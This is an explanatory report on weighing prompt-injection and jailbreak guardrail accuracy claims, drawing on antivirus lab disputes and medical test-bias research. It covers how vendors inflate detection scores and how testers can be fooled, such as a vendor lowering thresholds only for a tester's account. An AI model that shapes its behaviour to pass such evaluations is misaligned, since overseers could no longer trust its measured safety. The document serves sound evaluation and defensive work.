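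Anthropic has published flag rates for classifiers that guard its Claude models against jailbreaks seeking dangerous scientific information. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that its successor refused 0.05% of production traffic in its first week.

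A flag rate counts correct and mistaken flags together, so neither kind can exceed it. The false-positive rate would be about 0.05% if all the refusals in that 0.05% were mistakes. If they were all correct, the classifiers would have caught attacks in only one request in 2,000. The flag rate doesn't measure how many attacks they missed.

A customer can't assume its own rate will match Anthropic's average of 0.38%. The early classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science exam. A chemistry company would have had a far higher rate than the average.

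Base rates also vary by application. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) points out that people chatting directly with a model have little reason to plant injections against themselves. An application that summarises strangers' emails or web pages is much more exposed. A model provider that screens both kinds of traffic will therefore see a lower base rate than the email application alone would.

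### Estimating a base rate by random sampling

A company can measure its own base rate by drawing messages at random from all its traffic, flagged and unflagged, and having people label them without seeing the guardrail's verdicts. If 3,000 independent messages contain no attacks, the company can use the rule of three to put the base rate below about 0.1%. Measuring a much lower rate requires labeling many more messages, because at one attack in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 would contain only about three attacks.

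Labelling all the flagged messages and a random sample of the others takes less work. In the earlier example of 100,000 messages, analysts confirmed 450 attacks among the flagged messages and estimated about 199 more from a sample of 2,000 unflagged ones. Together these give a base rate of 0.65%, with a range from 0.50% to 0.96%.

It is tempting to skip the labelling and work backwards from the share of messages that the guardrail flags:

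base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a guardrail flags 1.2% of messages, and the vendor says it catches 95% of attacks with 1% false positives. The formula gives a base rate of 0.2%. But if the false-positive rate on this company's messages is really 1.2%, the same calculation gives zero. When attacks are rare, a small error in the vendor's false-positive rate can make the estimated base rate badly wrong.

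The estimate also goes out of date. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's report of a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. A change of that size would hardly affect the precision figures above, but a single attacker who finds an application can multiply its base rate overnight.

### The case for very low false-positive rates

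Because attacks are rare, Jacob and colleagues argue that developers should judge detectors at false-positive rates of 1% and well below. They doubt that any model provider would want a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use. Their detector, PromptShield, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.998, close to the maximum of 1. The table shows its results at four false-positive rates, scaled to a million messages of which 1,000 are attacks.

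| False-positive rate | Catch rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 948 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 878 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 653 | 999 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 475 | 500 | 49% |

About half of PromptShield's alarms are real when it is set so strictly that it misses more than half the attacks. Its performance in practice may be slightly worse, because Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the same data they used for the test, which they say they regret. Still, at a 0.1% false positive rate, the best rival caught only 9.4% of attacks.

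The area under the curve averages over every threshold, so it also ranked the rival detectors in the wrong order. Meta's PromptGuard scored 0.874 and InjecGuard 0.765, but at a 1% false positive rate InjecGuard caught 20% of the attacks and PromptGuard 13%.

Running two filters in sequence can soften the trade-off. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that uses little compute to screen all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. Suppose a first filter catches 95% of attacks with 5% false positives. Of the million messages above, it sends 950 attacks and 49,950 harmless messages to the second filter, which raises the base rate from 0.1% to 1.9%. If the second filter catches 95% of attacks with 1% false positives, it flags about 900 attacks and 500 harmless messages, for a precision of 64%. Used alone, the second filter would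 have a precision of 9%. The gain shrinks if both filters make mistakes on the same messages, so a vendor should test the pair together.

### When low precision is worth its cost

Some security researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes models that look for malicious uses of ordinary computer commands. The models produced many more false positives than expected, which the paper attributes to the base-rate fallacy. It still argues against tuning the models to remove these false alarms, because having analysts sift through them is better than missing a real attack.

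Whether that is right depends on what each error costs. At DKnownAI's measured rates and a base rate of one in 1,000, only 1% of alarms are real, so the product raises about 100 false alarms for each attack it catches. If each false alarm costs $5 in staff time, catching an attack costs about $500. That is too much to pay if the typical attack only makes a chatbot say something silly. It is well worth paying if the typical attack makes an agent wire $50,000 to a stranger, since preventing that loss would justify up to 10,000 false alarms.

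The same reasoning can be used to set a threshold. The table below shows the total cost of PromptShield's misses and false alarms on the million messages above, at $5 per false alarm and three different costs per missed attack.

| False-positive rate | Missed attack costs $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50,500 | $55,200 | **$102,000** |
| 0.5% | $26,200 | **$37,200** | $147,000 |
| 0.1% | $8,500 | $39,700 | $352,000 |
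| 0.05% | **$7,700** | $55,000 | $527,000 |

The cheapest setting, in bold, moves from the strictest limit on false alarms to the loosest as missed attacks become more expensive. Raising the false positive rate from 0.5% to 1% catches 70 more attacks but adds 4,995 false alarms, which costs about $357 per extra attack caught. A company that would lose more than $357 to each missed attack should accept the 1% rate, even though only 9% of its alarms would be real.

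These sums assume that somebody reads every alarm carefully. At five minutes each, 9,990 false alarms take more than 800 hours, and Axelsson's operators would have stopped paying attention long before the end. If tired reviewers dismissed half of the real alarms, the 1% setting would stop 474 attacks, one fewer than the 0.05% setting, which raises about a twentieth as many false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course, in which a firm delays its response to an alarm.

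Guardrails that block automatically need no reviewers, but each false alarm disrupts a customer instead, and $5 may be too low an estimate of its cost if some customers leave. A company can limit these disruptions by using a stricter filter only where a missed attack would be ruinous. If 1% of an agent's actions move money, a filter that wrongly stops 10% of those wrongly stops 0.1% of all the agent's actions.

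## What has security product testing learned about vendors and tests?

Antivirus companies advertised catch rates long before anyone sold an AI guardrail, and outside laboratories have been testing their products for at least twenty years. Vendors and laboratories have fought over who supplies the malware, which version of a product the laboratory receives, who may publish the results and who pays. Guardrail vendors and their testers are likely to have the same disputes.

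### Cylance's malware samples

Cylance sold an antivirus product, CylancePROTECT, that used machine learning to estimate how likely a file was to be malicious. It urged customers to distrust published tests and gave them malware samples so they could run their own. A software engineer who did so in the fall of 2016 found that CylancePROTECT flagged all 48 of the files Cylance had supplied, while rival products flagged fewer. The engineer, other researchers and the news site Ars Technica examined the nine files that looked harmless and found malware in only two, according to SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry*. SC Media's *Cylance denies providing fake malware samples* also reports seven harmless files.

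If the other 41 files were real malware, CylancePROTECT caught all 41 and flagged all seven harmless files too. A product that made no mistakes would have flagged only the 41 and appeared to miss 15% of the malware. Cylance's false-positive rate on the harmless files was 100%, although we can't tell from seven broken pieces of malware how often it would flag ordinary software. SecurityWeek calculated a false-positive rate of just over 14.5%, but that is 7/48, the share of Cylance's alarms that were false.

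Cylance's explanation is believable. Cylance (2017) wrote that it had downloaded files that at least ten antivirus products already recognised, then run them through packing programs, which compress files and change the fingerprints that many products look up. The aim was reasonable, because testing with files that every product already recognises doesn't show how any of them handles new malware. But packing sometimes broke the files, and Cylance passed on copies that no longer ran. It said this happened "only by accident" and that it had since started checking that samples worked before sharing them.

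Accidental errors can still favour the company that makes the samples. Chad Skipper, a Cylance vice president, told SC Media that a broken sample still has the earmarks of malware. A product that detects malware by those earmarks will probably flag the broken sample, while a product that monitors what a program does will correctly let it through. The test then counts the false alarm as a catch and the correct verdict as a miss, as any test with a circular oracle would.

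Vikram Phatak, who ran the testing firm NSS Labs, told SecurityWeek that Cylance's mistake was in its execution, not its approach. John Shaw of Sophos, a rival vendor, thought a single customer could hardly run a test that was both realistic and large enough to be statistically useful. Both are probably right. A customer can learn a lot from its own small test, but only if someone independent of the vendors has checked the samples.

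Cylance and its rivals accused each other in 2016 of rigging the settings in product comparisons. Sophos (2016) wrote that a customer at a Cylance demonstration in Las Vegas asked to see how Cylance had configured Sophos's product and found that default protections were off. By Sophos's account, the customer then saw its product win once Cylance had turned them back on. Cylance made the same complaint about a video in which Sophos's product beat its own, alleging that Sophos had "purposely disabled key features", according to CRN's *Cylance, Sophos Trade Heated Words*. Neither charge is proven, and a viewer can't settle either one by watching a demonstration.

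Cylance's test results also varied between laboratories. AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas' *Product Comparative Test* (2016) compared Cylance's product with Kaspersky's, and the two laboratories paid for the test themselves. A few months later, MRG Effitas ran another comparison at Sophos's request. Barker's *Cylance outshines competition in AV testing stakes* (2017) describes a study in which a third laboratory, AV-TEST, compared Cylance with five older vendors, including Kaspersky and Sophos.

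| Test | Cylance | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016, malware live on the internet | 92% | Kaspersky 98% |
| June 2016, malware minutes old | 91% | Sophos 97% |
| Reported February 2017, new and unknown malware, partly offline | over 97% | average of 42% for five vendors |

All three results could be accurate. Many antivirus products look up suspicious files on the vendor's servers, so they lose some of their protection when the computer is disconnected. Cylance's product probably lost less. The first two rows matter more to a company whose computers are nearly always online, while the third may matter more to one that runs machines on ships or in factories cut off from the internet.

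The report of the February 2016 test also gives two percentages for the same result. In a separate part of the test, Cylance stopped 29 of 40 exploits (attacks through flaws in other software), or 72.5%, but the summary lists it as 63% "protected". The lower figure comes from a points system that gave five points for stopping an exploit before any of its code ran and four for stopping it later. Cylance stopped 10 exploits before any code ran and 19 later, so it scored 126 points out of 200. The system is defensible and the report explains it, but a reader who saw only the summary would think Cylance had missed 37% of the exploits instead of 27.5%.

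### Qihoo 360's two configurations

A vendor can also send the laboratory a product that its customers don't use. On April 30, 2015, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin accused the Chinese antivirus company Qihoo 360 of doing so. Qihoo's software contained four detection engines, including one licensed from Bitdefender, a rival, and one of its own called QVM. Every version Qihoo submitted had Bitdefender's engine on and QVM off, according to the laboratories' joint statement, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*. By default, ordinary users had QVM on and Bitdefender's engine off. The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015) reported that the laboratories believed this gave users much weaker protection and a higher chance of false alarms.

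The three laboratories revoked all the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo that year. Qihoo denied any manipulation. According to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*, the company said that it had declared the configuration when it submitted the software, that its own engine suited users with less powerful devices, and that the laboratories' standards were out of date. It then withdrew from their tests.

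Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences* reported that Qihoo also claimed all Chinese antivirus firms adjust their software for Western laboratories, because Western users behave differently online. Qihoo named Baidu and Tencent, and BetaNews' *Antivirus tool stripped of awards after cheating* (2015) reported that the laboratories did find flags in some products that referred to testers by name. Such a flag would let a product behave differently for a tester, but it doesn't prove cheating. Qihoo's reasons for having two configurations may also have been genuine, but users who chose the product for its certificate still got it with the certified engine switched off.

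The laboratories' remedy was to name the configuration next to the score. In October 2017, AV-TEST listed two versions of Qihoo's Total Security. The one with the default engine got 1 point out of 6 for protection, and the one with engines from Avira and Bitdefender got 4. Both got 3.5 for usability, which includes false alarms. The default setting in that later version therefore gave users much weaker protection, but the scores showed no sign of more false alarms.

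### How antivirus laboratories count false alarms

AV-Comparatives has included false alarms in its public tests since August 2008, so that a product can't reach a high protection rate simply by flagging more files, according to its *Spotlight on security*. The laboratory runs each product on clean files and counts how many the product flags. *False Alarm Test* (2026) calls a high malware score "effortless" for a vendor that doesn't mind false alarms.

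In a false-alarm test, choosing the clean files is harder than counting how many the product flags. AV-Comparatives' *Comparative tests of antivirus software* acknowledges that no such test can be definitive, because nobody has a copy of every legitimate file. For the 2016 comparison of Cylance and Kaspersky, the laboratories chose 100 applications that download sites listed as popular, new or recommended, then downloaded each from its developer's website and installed it. They also added a few clean files that had caused disputes in earlier tests. They considered testing only the most popular programs a waste of time, because vendors usually notice and fix false alarms on those within hours. Cylance wrongly blocked one item and Kaspersky none, which is not a meaningful difference in a test of about 100 items.

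AV-Comparatives allows ten false alarms on its set of clean files before it lowers a product's rating, according to its *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025). It reports how common each wrongly flagged file is, but does not base its ratings on that alone. When vendors point out that a false alarm affected only a rare file, AV-Comparatives replies that the same detection rule can later cause a false alarm on a common one. The same reply applies when a guardrail vendor dismisses a false alarm because the prompt was odd.

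Laboratories also make mistakes about clean files. In June 2006, Virus Bulletin reported that the antivirus program avast! had raised three false alarms. After talking to the program's developer, Alwil, and rechecking the files, Virus Bulletin decided that they should not have been in its set of clean files. It removed them, apologised and gave avast! the award it had withheld, according to Virus Bulletin's *False positive reduction* (2006). No other product's result changed.

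That correction was probably right, but vendors only dispute labels that hurt their scores. Reviewing only disputed labels therefore biases scores upward, just as rechecking only the items a guardrail got "wrong" does. Publishing the number of disputes lets readers judge the effect. In one malware test, AV-Comparatives received 38 disputes, just under two per vendor, and accepted 25. According to its *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test*, all the disputed files did something suspicious, none was corrupted or clearly harmless, and the disputes changed no rankings or awards.

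### The AMTSO standard, step by step

Vendors and laboratories have tried to agree on a common test procedure through the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a nonprofit whose members include both. Global Security Mag's *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards* reports that when members approved draft standards in 2017, AMTSO said several recent controversies over published tests had shown the need for them. Version 1.2 of AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) sets out the following steps.

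1. The tester notifies every vendor whose product it may test, at most two months and at least five business days before the start. A vendor can ask to be left out, but the tester doesn't have to agree.
2. The tester supplies a test plan. It describes the purpose, the types of threat, the policy on versions and settings, where the samples come from, how the tester will confirm that they are malicious, and how it will score the results. AMTSO puts the plan on its website by the time the results come out.
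3. Any vendor in the test may become a "participant" at no extra charge. It must then disclose any feature that interferes with testing, any conflict of interest, and any material difference between the tested product and the one customers get. In return, it may check how the tester configured its product and publish comments on the result.
4. The tester treats all products equally, whoever commissioned the test. It would be unfair, for example, to show the samples to some vendors in advance or to let only some products update. Vendors may not change their products in order to influence the test.
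5. After the test, the tester may let vendors examine the evidence and dispute results. This step is optional, and the tester can charge for it or offer it only to some vendors. If access was limited and only some vendors used it, the report must say which.
6. The published report discloses who funded the test, how the tester obtained the products, any conflicts of interest, and what other services vendors could have bought from the tester. If the party that commissioned the test chose the samples, the report must disclose that too.

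One rule for testers is that if a product behaves very strangely, such as falling from 90% detection to 0% from one month to the next, they must try to contact the vendor and not just report that the product is defective. In the guardrail comparison described earlier, Yang found that an adapted version of NeMo Guardrails flagged 98.4% of harmless actions. A message to NVIDIA might have uncovered a fault in the setup before publication.

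The third step is aimed at cases like Qihoo's. AMTSO calls a product made to do well in tests, and not distributed to ordinary users, a "golden sample". But the rule relies on vendors to report their own golden samples, and the many vendors that don't become participants have no duty to disclose anything. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) covers a test of eight products in which only Avast and Avira were participants. In AMTSO's *AppEsteem UwS Handling Certification 2024 (series)* (2024), five vendors were participants and 19 were not.

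The record of the MRG Effitas test shows that the laboratory gave notice on May 20, 2026, started testing on May 26 and published the results on August 24. Vendors could comment on them until September 1. The six days' notice would have fallen short of the five business days required by version 1.2 of AMTSO's standard, which counts only Monday to Thursday as business days, but AMTSO confirmed this test under the newer version 1.3.

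AMTSO's confirmation means that a tester followed the procedure in its standard, which AMTSO warns does not assure the accuracy of test results. AMTSO commits to finishing its check within two business days of the end of a test, which is enough time to read the documents but far too little to repeat any of the work. Version 1.2 of the standard sets no minimum number of samples and does not require a test for false positives, though AMTSO has separate guidelines on them. A laboratory could follow every step and still publish a score of 100% based on 30 badly chosen files.

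Security vendors also employed ten of the 15 people in the AMTSO working group that wrote version 1.2 of the rules, and test laboratories employed two. A fair tester would follow most of the rules anyway, so the makeup of the group matters less for what the standard contains than for how vendors use it. If vendors agree to be tested only by laboratories that follow the standard, they gain some control over who can test them.

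### Who pays the tester

AMTSO's standard allows entry fees, paid consultancy and paid access to disputes if the test plan or the report discloses them. Laboratories also supply vendors with advertising material, such as the certificate and logo that AV-TEST offers certified vendors. A laboratory can also earn money after a test by selling the full report or charging vendors to reprint it, and the AMTSO standard leaves those terms to the tester.

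These arrangements give a laboratory some reason to keep vendors happy. A vendor that does badly has no use for a badge or a reprint and may not pay to enter the next test. Laboratories that depend on this income can also attract vendors by making the test easier for everyone. When every product scores 99% and earns a badge, buyers learn very little about which one is better.

But a result isn't wrong just because a vendor paid for the test. The two 2016 tests of Cylance offer a rough check. AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas measured 92% protection in a test they funded themselves, and MRG Effitas measured 91% in one that Sophos, a competitor, had requested. The samples were different, so the similar scores could be luck, but there is no sign that Sophos's involvement lowered Cylance's score.

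A vendor's request can also shape what the laboratory tests. For AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Endpoint Protection Test*, Bitdefender asked for an extra part measuring how products handle unknown malware. AV-Comparatives also set the products from CrowdStrike and SentinelOne to maximum and activated every feature in Bitdefender's, but left those from Cylance, Kaspersky, McAfee, Symantec and Carbon Black at their defaults. It disclosed all this and explained that some products have high protection by default or don't allow changes. To compare the catch rates, readers still need each product's false alarms at those settings.

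### Who may publish a result

Some vendors have tried to control testing by restricting access to the product. For their 2016 comparison, AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas tried to buy a Cylance licence through two resellers, one in Italy and one in Austria, but could not get one, so they used a third party's licence. Sophos says that Cylance invoked licence terms and threatened the reseller that had given Sophos access to CylancePROTECT, and that Sophos took down its comparison video to protect the reseller. Sophos also complained that Cylance was using Sophos's software in public demonstrations "in violation of end user licenses".

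Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results without the vendor's consent. Lawyers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose published benchmark displeased the database company Oracle in the 1980s. New York's attorney general sued Network Associates, which then owned McAfee antivirus, over such a clause, and in 2003 a judge ordered the company to stop using the wording because it was deceptive. The ruling left open whether a more carefully worded ban would be lawful. If a guardrail's licence contains such a ban, the vendor's own figures may be the only public ones, so a buyer who plans to share results should read the licence first.

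In February 2017, CrowdStrike sued the testing laboratory NSS Labs to stop it from publishing a group test of products that protect company computers. CrowdStrike said it had declined to take part in the public test because NSS Labs had failed to do basic fact-checking during earlier private testing. NSS Labs published the test anyway, according to SecurityWeek's *Simmering Tensions in the Antivirus World Erupt Again*. The test covered 13 vendors, and NSS Labs (2017) states that it took no payment for including Cylance, one of the 13.

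CrowdStrike's complaint turned out to have substance. The two companies settled in 2019, and NSS Labs withdrew its result for CrowdStrike, acknowledging that the test had been incomplete and that it had not properly configured the product. Even an independent laboratory can fail to switch on the right features, which is a good reason to let vendors check their settings before a test, but not to let them block the report.

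NSS Labs filed its own lawsuit on September 18, 2018, accusing CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO of conspiring to restrict testing in violation of antitrust law, according to CyberScoop's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors*. It claimed that the vendors allowed only testers that complied with AMTSO's standard to test their products, MSSP Alert reported. NSS Labs was itself involved in AMTSO.

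A court dismissed the complaint in August 2019 for failing to state a legal claim. NSS Labs filed an amended version in October, and the remaining defendants again asked the court to dismiss it, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that represented Symantec. On December 3, NSS Labs dropped the case but kept the right to sue again. NSS Labs (2019) maintained that it had found evidence of vendors conspiring to avoid independent tests when it sued. The case ended before any court weighed that evidence, so the allegation remains unproven.

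NSS Labs closed in October 2020, citing the effects of the pandemic. For several years, buyers were without one of the few laboratories willing to publish results against a vendor's wishes. The name has since returned, and in 2026 NSS Labs and another firm, SecureIQLab, tested AI guardrails.

### MITRE's evaluations and the 100% scores

MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs cybersecurity programs, published test results without scores or rankings. Its ATT&CK catalogue lists the techniques that attackers use. Since 2019, its ATT&CK Evaluations have imitated a known group of attackers each year and recorded which steps each vendor's product detected. Taking part is voluntary. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) describes the test as effectively an open-book exam, because MITRE announces the threat in advance and vendors can adjust their products during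 the test.

Vendors calculated their own scores. In 2022, SentinelOne reported 108 detections out of 109, or 99%. In 2023, Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect result, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also advertised 100%, counting any detection of an attack step, even if their products had logged the step without raising an alert. The average that year was 73%. The word "caught" can be just as ambiguous in a guardrail vendor's advertising.

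At first, a product lost little in MITRE's test by raising too many alarms. In 2024, MITRE added more background noise and began recording the volume of alerts, and its criteria now include false positives. Some vendors responded by choosing settings to suit the test. Techzine reports that they turned all kinds of noise into alerts, which would have overwhelmed a real security team. Forrester, a research firm, judged that year's high scores unreliable. So measuring false alarms helps only if they count against the product and readers look at them alongside the detections.

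Several of the largest vendors then left the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations. Microsoft announced on June 13, 2025, that it was withdrawing to put its resources into its own security program and new products (Selvaraj, 2025, *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*). SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on September 12 and gave similar reasons. SentinelOne (2025) said it was prioritizing its product and engineering work. Palo Alto Networks also used its statement to advertise "100% technique-level detections" in the previous two rounds.

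MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, largely accepted these explanations. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), Clancy said that participating takes a lot of staff time, and admitted that MITRE may have made the 2025 test too hard and had let its yearly forum with vendors lapse. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater", in which companies spend heavily on publicity instead of better security. CrowdStrike stayed in the 2025 round and was one of the vendors that reported 100% detection.

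Nobody outside the three companies can tell whether they left to save money or to avoid a bad result. The number of participating vendors fell from 30 in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. In 2024, two-thirds of the participants detected less than half of the attack steps. Techzine reports that the average in 2025 was close to 100%, and attributes this partly to the departure of weaker participants. An average can rise for that reason even if no product has improved, so a buyer who sees a high average in a voluntary test should check who took part the year before.

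In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, Forrester still favours outside evaluations, especially when evaluators share the data. But a Forrester analyst told SecurityWeek that a vendor who claims 100% is probably showing only part of its results, using unrealistic settings, or treating the exercise as a competition.

### Where guardrails differ from antivirus products

A guardrail vendor could give testers a different version of its product, as Qihoo did, with less risk of discovery. Anyone who downloaded Qihoo's software could compare the public version with the one sent for testing. Many guardrails run on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can see which account sent each request and could lower the threshold for a tester's account alone. There is no evidence that any guardrail vendor has done this. A tester can guard against it by buying the service under an ordinary customer's name, or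 by sending some of the same items through a real customer's account and comparing the verdicts.

Unannounced testing also suits cloud guardrails, which can change at any time. AMTSO already uses it to certify engines that scan files for other services. The certificate covers detection and false positives and lasts a year. During that year, a laboratory repeats the test twice without warning.

Other antivirus methods transfer less well, mainly because malware is easier to label than a prompt. A laboratory can settle most cases without relying on anyone's opinion by running a suspicious file on an unprotected computer and watching what happens. In the 2016 comparison, MRG Effitas used an exploit only if it had first infected an unprotected copy of Windows. However, some malware doesn't run when it detects a test machine, and AV-Comparatives' 38 disputes show that some files are hard to classify.

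A guardrail tester can similarly send a prompt injection to an unprotected agent, but an attempt that fails there may still work on another agent. A borderline request can't be checked by running it, so people have to label it. Guardrail testers therefore need to measure how much their labellers disagree, which antivirus testers can often do without.

Clean files are also easier to collect than harmless messages. A popular program is the same file on millions of computers, so a laboratory can download much of what antivirus customers use. The messages and documents that a guardrail screens are mostly private, and new ones arrive every day. A laboratory's false-positive rate is therefore a less reliable guide to how many false alarms a buyer will see with a guardrail than with an antivirus product. An antivirus vendor can also correct a false alarm for every customer by marking one file as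 safe. If a guardrail vendor marks one sentence as safe, that doesn't help the next customer who phrases it differently.

The same difference affects what a laboratory should do with the attacks a product missed. AMTSO encourages testers to give vendors enough information to check and fix their failures. With malware, this helps users because the same file may be attacking other people that day. A guardrail vendor that receives the missed prompts can train on them and score higher the next time, with little improvement against attacks that are worded differently. A guardrail laboratory can share examples so the vendor can check the labels, but it should then replace them with new ones for the next round.

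## What has medicine learned from makers who evaluate their own tests?

Companies that make blood tests and diagnostic software often run the studies behind their own accuracy claims, as guardrail vendors do. Medical researchers have compared hundreds of accuracy studies to measure how much particular flaws inflate results, and regulators have had to decide what makers may claim.

### How much a flawed design inflates accuracy

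These comparisons use the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines both kinds of error in one number. It divides the odds that a test flags someone with the disease by the odds that it flags someone without it:

diagnostic odds ratio = (patients flagged / patients missed) / (healthy people flagged / healthy people passed)

A test that can't tell the two groups apart has a ratio of 1. The invented guardrail described earlier caught 90 of 100 attacks and flagged 18 of 900 harmless items, so its ratio is (90/10) / (18/882), or 441.

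Researchers measure the effect of a flaw by taking many studies of the same medical test and dividing the odds ratio in the studies with the flaw by the odds ratio in those without it. A result above 1 means the flaw makes the test look better than it is. The table gives results from a 1999 analysis of 218 test evaluations and a 2006 analysis of 487 studies.

| Flaw in the medical study | Guardrail equivalent | Inflation (95% interval) | Analysis |
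|---|---|---|---|
| Compares known patients with a separate healthy group | Obvious attacks and plainly harmless text from separate sources | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 1999 |
| Uses one reference standard for positive results and another for negative ones | Experts read flagged messages, but only complaints reveal misses | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1999 |
| Doesn't say what counts as a positive result | No threshold, or no definition of "caught" | 1.7 (1.1–2.5) | 1999 |
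| Collects the data after the fact | Old logs that nobody gathered for a test | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) | 2006 |
| Doesn't enrol patients consecutively | The vendor picks which messages to include | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) | 2006 |
| Doesn't describe the patients | No description of the test items | 1.4 (1.1–1.7) | 1999 |
| Lets the person applying the reference standard see the test result | Labellers see the guardrail's verdict | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 1999 |

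The largest effect comes from spectrum bias, the absence of difficult cases. The 2006 analysis estimated the inflation from comparing severe cases with healthy people at 4.9, higher than the 1999 figure. But only five of its studies had that design, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so the newer estimate adds little.

Leaving out a description can't change a result, so the two rows about missing descriptions probably mean that poorly described studies tend to have other faults too. If a vendor doesn't report its threshold or test items, a buyer can reasonably treat that as a mild warning.

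Suppose a vendor reports that its guardrail catches 95% of attacks with 1% false positives, so the odds of catching an attack are 19 to 1. If the evaluation's design inflated the odds ratio by a factor of 3.0 and the false-positive rate is right, the true odds are 6.3 to 1, which is a catch rate of 86%. The interval of 2.0 to 4.5 for the inflation gives catch rates from 81% to 90%.

That would be a poor standard discount for guardrail claims, because the gaps for guardrails can be far larger. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in one of Liu's test sets and 2.1% in another at the same false-positive rate, which implies odds ratios that differ by a factor of about 900. PIGuard had been trained on data like the first set, and blood tests have no close parallel to that training.

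Some flaws also make a test look worse. In the 2006 analysis, studies of patients whom a doctor had referred for the test reported about half the odds ratio of studies that took everyone with certain symptoms. A larger analysis of 705 studies found a statistically significant effect for only one flaw, the use of different reference standards (1.8, interval 1.0–3.1). The other effects varied too much between medical tests to be significant. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that the odds ratio can also fail to show a bias, because a flaw that raises both the catch rate and the false-positive rate may leave the ratio near its true value.

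Few medical studies avoid all of these problems. In the 1999 analysis, 15 of the 218 evaluations met all eight of the researchers' criteria, and in the 2006 analysis, only one of 487 studies had no design flaw. A guardrail vendor's test with one or two flaws is therefore no worse than most published medical studies.

### STARD and QUADAS-2

Medical researchers responded with two kinds of checklist, one for reporting a study and one for judging it. The main reporting checklist, STARD 2015, has 30 items. More than 200 biomedical journals endorse it, and studies that follow it report their key details better, according to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Predict and Manage Complications in Patients With Multimorbidity*.

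Studies following STARD should report the four-cell table of results, from which a reader can calculate any of the usual measures. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of programs that analyze children's breathing sounds, found that many studies didn't give enough figures to reconstruct the table, even from the percentages. Guardrail vendors who publish only an F1 or an accuracy figure also leave readers unable to reconstruct it.

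STARD-AI, an extension for artificial intelligence, came out on September 15, 2025, according to EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it adds questions about where the data came from, who annotated them and how, how the developers built the algorithm, and whether anyone evaluated it on outside data. These questions would apply to a guardrail study almost unchanged.

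*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* notes three drawbacks of the extension: its length may put researchers off, AI may outpace it, and it only works if researchers, journals and regulators adopt it. Journals can enforce the checklist by refusing papers that omit it, but no one has that power over a vendor's web page.

A complete report can also describe a bad test. A vendor could follow STARD faithfully by stating that its engineers wrote every attack, labelled every item and chose the threshold afterwards. Reviewers can use a form called QUADAS-2 to judge whether such choices matter in other researchers' studies. The University of Bristol's *QUADAS-2* page lists its four domains: patient selection, the index test (the test under study), the reference standard, and flow and timing. *The Quality assessment of diagnostic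 accuracy studies* (Wright, 2015) reproduces the form. The reviewer answers short questions with yes, no or unclear, then rates each domain's risk of bias as low, high or unclear. For the first three domains, the reviewer also rates how well the study fits the review's question.

The form works for a guardrail study if you replace "patients" with "items". In a hypothetical study, a vendor takes 500 jailbreaks from an online forum and 500 harmless questions from a trivia site. Two outside contractors label every item without seeing the guardrail's verdicts. The vendor then runs the product, picks the threshold with the best F1, leaves out 40 items on which the product timed out, and reports a 95% catch rate. A bank wants to know whether the product would protect an assistant that reads customers' emails.

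| Domain | What the reviewer finds | Risk of bias | Concern about fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | Attacks and harmless items come from separate sources, and neither is a random sample | High | High, because the bank screens emails, not trivia |
| Index test | The vendor chose the threshold after seeing the results | High | Low, if the bank gets the same version and threshold |
| Reference standard | Two people labelled each item without seeing the verdicts | Low | High, because the labels mark jailbreaks and the bank fears instructions hidden in emails |
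| Flow and timing | Every item got the same kind of label, but 40 are missing from the results | High | Not rated |

If all 40 missing items were attacks, the vendor's 95% means the product caught 437 of 460. If the product also lets messages through when it times out, its true catch rate on this test set is 437 out of 500, or 87%.

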